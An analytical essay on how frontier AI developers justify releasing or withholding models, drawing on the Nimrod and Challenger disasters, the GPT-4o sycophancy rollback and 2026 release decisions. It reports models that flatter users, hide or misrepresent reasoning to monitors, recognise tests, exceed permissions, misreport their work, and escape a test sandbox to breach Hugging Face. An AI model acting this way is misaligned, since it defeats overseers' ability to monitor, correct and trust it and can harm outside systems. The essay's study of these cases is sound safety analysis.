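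In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of March 2025, and accuse the developers of claiming to know more than they do. All three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they were writing for themselves, not for the institute as a whole.

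Collman and colleagues complain that the policies treat what a test measured as what a model can do, although users may later get more out of the model. For instance, where Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose" certain risks, they would have it write of models that "we assess to" pose them. They have a more substantial example from Anthropic, which said it would make a "compelling case" that no danger it had left unevaluated was a substantial risk. The same policy left out highly persuasive models on the ground that Anthropic did not yet understand them well enough. They point out that a developer's failure to understand a danger does not show that the danger is small.

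Their main demand is that developers quantify risk, publishing estimates of the probability of a catastrophe even if these are guesses, as NASA often does for the chance of losing a mission. None of the five policies provided for such estimates or stated how much remaining risk was acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found a similar gap when they scored 12 companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. These scores measure companies' written promises, so actual practice could be better or worse.

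Developers have since become more open about their doubts, as Anthropic was about its biology tests when it changed its policy in February 2026. In December OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explained what each of the company's methods can reveal "and where it falls short". Infobae reports that OpenAI admitted its estimates of misbehaviour could be too high or too low if a model recognises that it is being tested. The charge of overconfidence fits these statements less well than it fitted the policies of early 2025.

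The companies still express their main conclusions in words and levels. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical dangers, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment remained "low". A "low" risk could mean one in 100, which is above the example limit of 0.1 per cent, or one in 100,000, which is below it.

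Most of the numbers in system cards measure what a model can do. For example, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on a difficult biological task, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. To estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe from these results, a reader would also need to know how many people might attempt an attack, how often the model would help them and how often they would succeed.

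Zvi, who discusses these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that Anthropic's judgements about such thresholds "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes". He thinks most of the decisions are good, and he agrees with this one, but he wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed it. He rejects Anthropic's separate judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not reached a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI had nearly doubled the pace of that research inside Anthropic. There would be less room for this disagreement if Anthropic had published a clearer threshold.

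The exact wording used to describe evidence also matters. In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk document on Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, it amended the document to make clear that attackers hired to test its monitoring system had tried to defeat only one key component (Anthropic, 2026). Readers who thought the original meant the whole system would have trusted the monitoring more than the tests justified.

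Collman and colleagues demand numbers, but the DeepMind review declines to put figures on the strength of the evidence in its main text, although it favours strict engineering methods. It explains that the estimates would have been too subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped too much to combine.

A guessed probability does not justify anything by itself, but a developer cannot show that a risk is below a limit without estimating its size. Giving a range, with reasons for each end, would let outsiders see where they disagree with the estimate. If careful experts can give only a very wide range, an honest report would include it, even if the upper end is above the limit.

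### Which releases the standard would block

The difficulties are greatest for the strongest models. Developers can still use inability, one of Clymer and colleagues' four arguments, for weak models and for dangers that a model clearly cannot cause. But OpenAI gave up that argument on cyberattacks for GPT-6.2 Astra when it rated the model Critical.

The company could argue instead that its safeguards would contain the model. But in its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than GPT-6 Astra at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. The newer model had also at first become easier to talk out of its refusals, and OpenAI then made adjustments. An argument that the model is trustworthy depends on tests of its behaviour, but it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. The last option is to defer to AI advisers, but someone would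 first have to justify trusting them.

None of this proves that the safety of such a model can't be justified. OpenAI may have stronger evidence than it has published, and it could make a narrower case for giving the most dangerous abilities to a few closely monitored customers. But developers have not yet published a case for general release of the most capable models that meets the standard, and anyone who insists on that standard should expect those models to be withheld from the public until the methods improve.

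## Whether a developer's conviction is evidence of safety

Tests cannot yet show with high confidence that the strongest models are safe, so a board may be tempted to rely also on the beliefs of the people who built them. No AI catastrophe has yet tested such beliefs, but there are records of what people believed before two aerospace disasters and before one release that OpenAI had to withdraw.

### The Nimrod safety case

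On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Nimrods had had a safety case only since the year before, after nearly four years' work costing more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In that inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

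*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the ministry left the Nimrod's safety case entirely to the manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base took no part, and few of them knew the safety case existed. The safety case left 40 per cent of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and officials signed it off during a slide presentation. The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss (reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*).

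Thirty years of flying was real evidence about the aircraft, but the aircraft had since changed. Engineers had modified it for refuelling in the air, and the fire broke out after a mid-air refuelling. The aircraft was also ageing, and from the late 1990s the air force was using it much more heavily.

The belief also undermined the safety case that should have tested it. The safety case came from the experts' trust in the aircraft, so a reader who treated the two as separate reasons for confidence would have counted one belief twice. A board runs the same risk if the staff who are sure of a model also write its safety case. Haddon-Cave hoped that the name "risk case" would make authors set out to manage risks instead of assuming safety. A British military manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now uses the Nimrod safety case to teach common mistakes.

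### Two estimates for the space shuttle

After the *Challenger* disaster, Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. In an appendix to the official report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

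Later evidence mostly supports Feynman's account of what the managers believed. A NASA paper, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, also gives their estimate as 1 in 100,000. But in the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA's director of shuttle operations gave the agency's old figure as 1 in 10,000. He added that a study done just after the accident had put the chance at 1 in 78, close to the engineers' estimate.

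The engineers now look too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flights to estimate how dangerous the early ones had been, and found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that the study put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with *Challenger*'s last. The newspaper may have simplified, since Orr (2015) cites a figure of 1 in 12 from the same study for the first flight. By either account, the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten and the managers by a factor of about ten thousand.

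The flight record alone cannot show whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 is nearer the truth. The probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss was about 0.8 per cent on the engineers' estimate, 0.7 per cent on the later one and 0.001 per cent on the managers' estimate.

Engineers also disagreed with one another about the probability of an accident caused by the main engines. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated it at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. The manufacturer's engineers were the most optimistic, so working closely on a machine does not guarantee a realistic view of its risks.

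Feynman could not tell whether the managers sincerely believed their figure or wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the shuttle. As with Clifford's shipowner, sincerity would not have made the flights safer. Feynman also found that the standards had slipped. US aviation regulators treat a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When NASA's engineers found cracks in the shuttle's engines, one rule they adopted let blades run up to the shortest time in which a crack had appeared. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, a definition by which no engine had failed. A developer that redefines a dangerous ability after its model shows signs of having it would make the same mistake.

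NASA had some reason to distrust calculated risks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, during the Apollo programme it paid General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home, and General Electric put it at less than 5 per cent. Six crews then landed and returned. In that case the engineers' confidence was a better guide than the estimate. But NASA drew too broad a lesson when it largely gave up calculating risk. Even the studies it commissioned after *Challenger* were several times too optimistic, according to Williams, Ross and Nieberding's *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, which attributes much of the error to analysts who counted failures of parts and left out human mistakes.

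### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which could harm users who relied on it for personal advice. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal.

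Before OpenAI released the update, experienced model designers spent time with it, as they do with each new version, in what the company calls a "vibe check". Several said the update "felt" slightly off, although their concern was mostly its tone and nobody named flattery as the fault. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had to choose between these results and the designers' unease. OpenAI released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

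The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model too agreeable. The trial then measured, among other things, whether users liked the answers, and a model that had learned to please people would score well on that measure because of this flaw. None of the company's release tests measured flattery, so only the human testers could have noticed it.

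OpenAI then promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the measured results look good. It also added tests for flattery, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would publish known limitations even for small updates. The programmer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake had been to trust the measurements over the testers (Willison, 2025). The essay *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* objects that a new test for flattery won't catch the next fault that nobody has thought to test for. The promise to act on testers' impressions partly answers this, because a person can notice a fault that no test covers.

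One case cannot show how reliable such impressions are. This one became famous because the testers were right, and OpenAI published no figures on how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. But unease can be useful even if it is usually mistaken. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. When they do feel uneasy, the chance of a fault rises from 10 per cent to

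(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25

or 25 per cent. The testers would be wrong three times out of four, and another week of testing would still be worth its cost.

### When insiders disagree

In November 2026 more insiders were worried, and they were much more alarmed. According to Mills, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. Her sources described internal tests in which the models were difficult or impossible to control, and said the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told her they feared executives would put profit before safety.

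An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". In these replies neither company denied that its staff were worried or claimed that the models were safe. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that executives do not always overrule such worries.

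The report is good evidence that serious alarm exists inside both companies, but little evidence of how common it is. The employees are unnamed, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out. Two dozen people who agree to talk to a reporter are not a fair sample of thousands of staff, and people who joined a company because they feared AI may be quicker to see danger. But employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's head of alignment also wrote publicly in September that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe".

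If equally informed people hold opposite convictions, at least some of them are wrong, and an outsider can't tell which from how sure they are. The board should find out exactly what they disagree about. The insiders in the Axios report seem to agree that the models are hard to control now but disagree about whether anyone will solve the problem. A forecast about that has no bearing on whether to release a model this month. When colleagues disagree about the present danger, they can often name a test whose result would change one side's mind, and the company can run it.

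Suppose the two groups still disagree after the test, and one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 while the other puts it at 1 in 100,000, the same gap as at NASA. Even if the board is 90 per cent sure that the optimists are right, its own estimate should be about 1 in 1,000, which just reaches the example limit of 0.1 per cent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the less likely view, as it does with a possible mistake in a safety argument. So when the limit is low, conviction of danger does count for more than conviction of safety. This follows from the arithmetic and doesn't require a special rule favouring caution.

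The two convictions should also be treated differently because a single demonstration can prove a model dangerous, while proving it safe requires ruling out every such demonstration. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) therefore proposes that researchers examine each claim of safety as though it were false. In his pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small and he judged the papers alone, but even the upper end of his margin of error put the share of papers citing such a check at only 28 per cent.

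Taken too far, this reasoning would let anyone stop a release by giving a frightening estimate of the risk. A board that assumed every warning had a 10 per cent chance of being right could never release anything. The weight a warning deserves depends on the reasons behind it and on how accurate the person's earlier warnings were.

### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement between companies creates a further problem, because the most confident company can act alone. Suppose five developers could each release a certain kind of model, and the model is in fact too dangerous to release. Each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

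1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41 per cent. With ten developers it would be 65 per cent.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, someone will take it more often than would be best. They assume that everyone wants only the common good, and the problem arises even if nobody is reckless, because the person who acts tends to be the one who has most underestimated the harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

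A developer can correct for the curse by treating its rivals' caution as evidence. Suppose five developers independently judge whether a release is safe, each is right nine times out of ten, and only one considers it safe. That developer's opinion cancels out one of the other four. Each of the remaining three multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the odds were even beforehand, they are now 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to one, so the confident developer is almost certainly wrong.

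Real developers are less independent than this. If all five rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one errs falls from 41 per cent towards 10 per cent. Their agreement is then also weaker evidence, because it tells us little more than one company's judgement would. A company may also withhold a model for commercial reasons unrelated to danger, so its rivals need to know why it waited.

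As a remedy, Bostrom and his colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, and quotes the philosophers' concession that it does not clearly pass their test against past events. The objection is strong for inventions and unpopular opinions, where society can usually survive a mistake and often gains from one stubborn person. It is weaker for a release that could kill millions, because history contains few such cases from which to learn how often the stubborn person would be right.

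The curse also works in reverse when everyone has a veto. If five reviewers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 per cent. A company that let any worried employee permanently stop a release would therefore withhold many harmless models. It would do better to let each employee force an investigation, with a deadline and a written answer.

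### When an expert's judgement belongs in a safety case

A developer can use an expert's judgement as evidence only if the expert has a track record that others can check, states the judgement as a probability, and leaves it open to challenge.

Feynman could show how absurd the NASA managers' estimate was because they had stated it as a probability. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" came with no probability, so nobody could have challenged it in the same way.

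Checking an expert's record is harder because she can't build one by predicting catastrophes, though she can build one by predicting the smaller events that come before them. Feynman observed that if a shuttle accident were fairly likely, earlier flights would show faults and near misses, as they did. NASA could have asked its managers to predict how deeply hot gas would erode the seals on the next flight and then measured the seals. An AI developer can ask its staff how likely outside testers are to get past a new filter within a month. If an expert gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 200 such events, about two should happen. If 20 happen, she is overconfident, and the developer should not rely on her when she calls a disaster unlikely. Even a good record on common events is only partial evidence that she can judge the likelihood of rare ones.

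Challenging a safety case works best when it is somebody's job, but Haddon-Cave passes on a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly that people often lack the skill to do it. Feynman thought the checking of the shuttle's flight software was of the highest quality. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. But Orr later documented errors in the same software that had put crews' lives at risk, so even a good challenge leaves some risk.

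The board can take a worry seriously even if it does not meet all these conditions. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update gave no probability, but if OpenAI had treated their unease as a defeater, it would have had to find the cause before the release. The veteran tester in the weapon example has a good record and does give a probability, one in 3,000, which is above the limit. The developer therefore has to find out what he has noticed or make a narrower claim. If he had said one in 50,000, the developer could cite his estimate in support of the release but would still need evidence that someone else could check for each step of its argument.

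## What withholding a model achieves

A board that can't justify a general release can still offer the model to a few customers, switch off its most dangerous functions or add safeguards. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for about nine months because it feared misuse, and released it after finding no strong evidence of it. The decisions below concern far more capable models.

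| Model | Decision | What the developer could not show | Who decided, and by what standard | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | General release with stricter safeguards | That the model could not give real help with weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its scaling policy, under that policy | Anthropic kept the safeguards for later top models, and dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 |
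| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Limited release to chosen organisations | That attackers could not exploit its hacking skill if the public had it | Anthropic, on its own judgement of the danger | Anthropic held Mythos back until June |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | General release without the strongest cyber functions | That the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks | OpenAI's leadership, under its Preparedness Framework | OpenAI trained a separate version for authorised security research |
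| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No release | That the model kept within its permissions and reported its work honestly | OpenAI, by its internal requirements for safety and alignment | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later |

Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters on a narrow range of weapons questions and better protection against theft of the model's weights. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but the model contained more knowledge of the subject than its predecessors.

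Mythos Preview posed a plainer danger because it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive work, though the company noted in its system card that its scaling policy had not required this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei as later writing that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". According to *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay by a former White House staff member, the US government revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, that June because of security fears. Anthropic was releasing new versions of Fable by September.

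OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a similar danger. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model even during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. In September, OpenAI released a version of Astra that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and let only a small group of testers use the model's full abilities.

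Later that month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and telling users what it had done. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models. But according to a Wall Street Journal interview with Jain that Zvi quotes, it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about its own actions, and it would continue without asking permission or use outside tools that might be unsafe.

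### Failed tests and missing evidence

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed its tests. A company that rejected the requirement to justify a model's safety would still have good reason to hold back a model with known faults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as normal business, according to Zvi, and said the model would not have been good for users. The decision shows that OpenAI will act on bad results, but it is little evidence of what the company would do with good results that were too limited to establish safety.

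The requirement to justify safety is meant for the second situation, in which the developer must withhold the model even though nobody has found a fault. Without the requirement, the developer would probably release it.

Opus 4 comes closest to this, and Anthropic released it. Someone who takes the strict position could accept that in principle. When Anthropic could no longer argue that the model was unable to help, it argued that safeguards would keep the help from reaching anyone dangerous, which is a legitimate change of argument. But to meet the standard, it would also have had to show that the safeguards kept the risk below a numerical limit set in advance, and its policy contained no such limit.

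Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are mixed cases, because the companies had established that the models had a dangerous ability but had to judge whether safeguards could contain it. Anthropic restricted access to all of Mythos Preview, and five months later OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's functions. OpenAI may have had better safeguards or been willing to accept more risk. Outsiders can't tell which, because the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk has no numerical threshold.

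Without a published pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can check that GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly over how the model reported its work. It released GPT-6.2 in November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes. OpenAI's own report on GPT-6.2, which Zvi quotes, rates it about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. This fault may well be milder than GPT-6.1's, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it.

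### Harm before release

Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but the model can still do damage while the company trains, tests or uses it, as happened in several of the worst incidents of 2026.

In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face. At least one of the models was unreleased, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Anthropic then looked for similar cases and reported that its own models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests.

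OpenAI tightened its controls over the following weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release, stronger isolation for untrusted code, and a new monitoring system. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In September, an agent in training used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. This did far less harm than the July breach, but it happened after OpenAI had started to improve its containment and involved a model that no customer could use.

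Withholding a model can remove much of its risk, but using it more heavily inside the company can cancel that benefit. Suppose a new model has a 0.08 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year through misuse by the public, and a 0.04 per cent chance of causing one through its own actions inside the company. Withholding it cuts the total risk from about 0.12 per cent to 0.04 per cent. If the company then uses the model for its own research, with three times as many agents as it had planned, and the internal risk rises in proportion, the total returns to 0.12 per cent. Anthropic made the same point when it told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

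These incidents do not justify releasing models early, however. Testers often lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so these failures may be more frequent than failures in ordinary use. Yet a released model runs in far more places, many of them unmonitored. A company needs to know whether its agents will attack a stranger's computers before it gives them to customers, but it should find out in an environment the agents cannot leave.

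By November OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, without live internet access. OpenAI writes that teams of its strongest models now continually try to escape their training environments or contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests containment directly, but it can only expose escape routes that those models find and reveal.

### How soon others catch up

Withholding a model delays the danger only until someone else offers the same abilities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Open models, whose weights are published, matter most because nobody can withdraw them. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*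 of December 2025, though the gap may have changed since.

These estimates measure general ability, and the gap in a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter. A rival that catches up may also withhold or restrict its model, which would make the protection last longer. Still, based on these figures, one company acting alone can probably expect the protection to last months.

Whether those months reduce the eventual harm depends on how people use them. Suppose a withheld model could find 3,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The developer gives it to a group of vetted defenders, who fix 100 a week. After 17 weeks a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone, and attackers find the 1,300 flaws that remain. If the developer had shown its model to nobody, attackers would have found all 3,000, and withholding the model would only have delayed them by four months.

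This was the reasoning behind giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and there is a lot to repair. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which Amodei called representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The approach works less well for biological weapons, because engineers can repair a program in days, but a few months is rarely long enough to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone.

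Withholding a model may also slow rivals. Competitors can train their own models on a released model's answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2. Competitors can't distill a model they can't query, though they may still learn from its existence that a certain ability is achievable.

Withholding a model could also persuade rivals to do the same, but there is little evidence of this from the autumn of 2026. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic, whose Opus 5.5 was then ahead, could respond by releasing no new top model until the end of the year unless someone caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 six weeks later. It paused general releases of new frontier models at the end of November, but by then OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale, so the two companies did not hold back at the same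 time. OpenAI has since complained that it makes such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Asking for the justification before training

Justifying a model's safety only at release is too late if the model can do harm before then. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. The guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 would go further by requiring safety documentation for every frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

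The documentation has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, staff and AI agents check the training material for tasks that reward cheating, and the company tracks whether the model recognises tests and blocks further progress if that recognition reaches set levels. For containment, partly trained versions of the model try to break out so that engineers can close the gaps. For monitoring, the company keeps records that nobody can alter, and a run stops automatically if no one responds to a serious alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.

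OpenAI also specified who has to approve a run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A colleague writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review both. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
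4. The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case and for the handling of any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause all the runs affected.

The dissent resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues borrowed from the Nimrod inquiry, and the last step treats a new problem as a defeater. The three vetoes may add less protection than they seem to, because the reviewers work for the same company and read the same documents. Three reviewers, like three safeguards, protect little better than one if they share a weakness. Zvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that one level of management does not hold all the power.

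He also wants OpenAI to count an incident from the moment a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, since we can learn as much about the model's behaviour from a blocked attempt as from a successful one. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if fully carried out, but still not a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. OpenAI calls such a case only an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines describe practices it is still introducing, and they set no limit on the risk a training run may impose.

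They also leave out deployment. OpenAI's account from November fills some of this gap by describing which protections the company relies on at each stage. During research, when the company knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Isolation becomes impractical as employees and then customers get access, so the company relies more on the model's own alignment and the controls built into the product.

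Anthropic intervened even earlier, by delaying the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a huge body of text. Mathur reports that more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, are moving to safety work. The company has also built restricted computing clusters that make the weights harder to steal. It is improving its training data and assessing the safety of major changes to its algorithms before adopting them.

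Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. The company waited because it was not satisfied with its own preparations, and no model had failed a test, because the model did not yet exist. The delay is therefore a better example of requiring developers to justify a model's safety than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. It also avoids risks that remain when a developer withholds a finished model, which could still attack someone or be stolen.

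Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. The blog does find one reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of "more than a month" in the document it filed in October before listing its shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure supports the claim that training was delayed, but not that the new safeguards are good enough.

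### What a delay costs

How much users lose when a model is withheld depends on what they can use instead. Customers who would have had GPT-6.1 Astra in October still had GPT-6 Astra, and got GPT-6.2 in November. OpenAI also hoped to train future models from the same base, so it did not lose all the work. When a rival sells a similar model, withholding prevents less harm, but honest users also lose less. A developer that defends a release by counting only the risk it adds to existing models should therefore count only the benefit it adds as well.

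The loss could be large for the strongest models, which have no close substitute, but limited access can preserve part of the benefit. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to help produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. It also reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library said they had verified the proof. Alpöge could do this work without a public release, but a small company with a useful idea and no contacts at Anthropic would have had to wait for one.

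Developers that withhold a model lose revenue and some of their lead. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leaders are a few months apart. Six weeks is over a third of a four-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing. Anthropic also kept selling models, including its newest Fable and Mythos models, which it had released three weeks earlier.

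Pauses can also delay safety research, because researchers who study how a powerful model misbehaves need access to one. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped much of the work in which its models ran code, and it then had to move projects one by one to more secure systems. It gave priority to safety and alignment work, which limits the delay but doesn't eliminate it.

The hardest drawback to avoid is that defenders lose access too. The skill that lets a model break into a system also lets it find the weakness before an attacker does, so a company that withholds the model from attackers also withholds it from hospitals and banks. OpenAI responded with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised research on software flaws. Riley explains in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the company trained it to stay within the targets a researcher has permission to examine, and based its safety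 test partly on the July breach. A specialised version gives defenders most of what they need without giving everyone access to the same functions.

But someone has to choose which defenders get early access. Large technology companies and banks are easy to vet, while a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of businesses rely on may never hear of the scheme. If a rival releases an equally capable model four months later, attackers can immediately use it to attack that program, and the volunteer will have had no time to prepare.

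## Who has to be persuaded before a release

A safety case needs a reviewer who did not write it and who can stop the release. Otherwise, a developer can meet the requirement to justify a model's safety with a document that persuades nobody. The reviewer could be the company's leaders, its board, an outside evaluator or a regulator.

### Leaders and directors

The leaders of a frontier company can refuse a release, as those of Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. They also have the most to lose by refusing, since the company's revenue, its lead over rivals and often their own fortunes depend on the model. Amodei writes, in a passage Zvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

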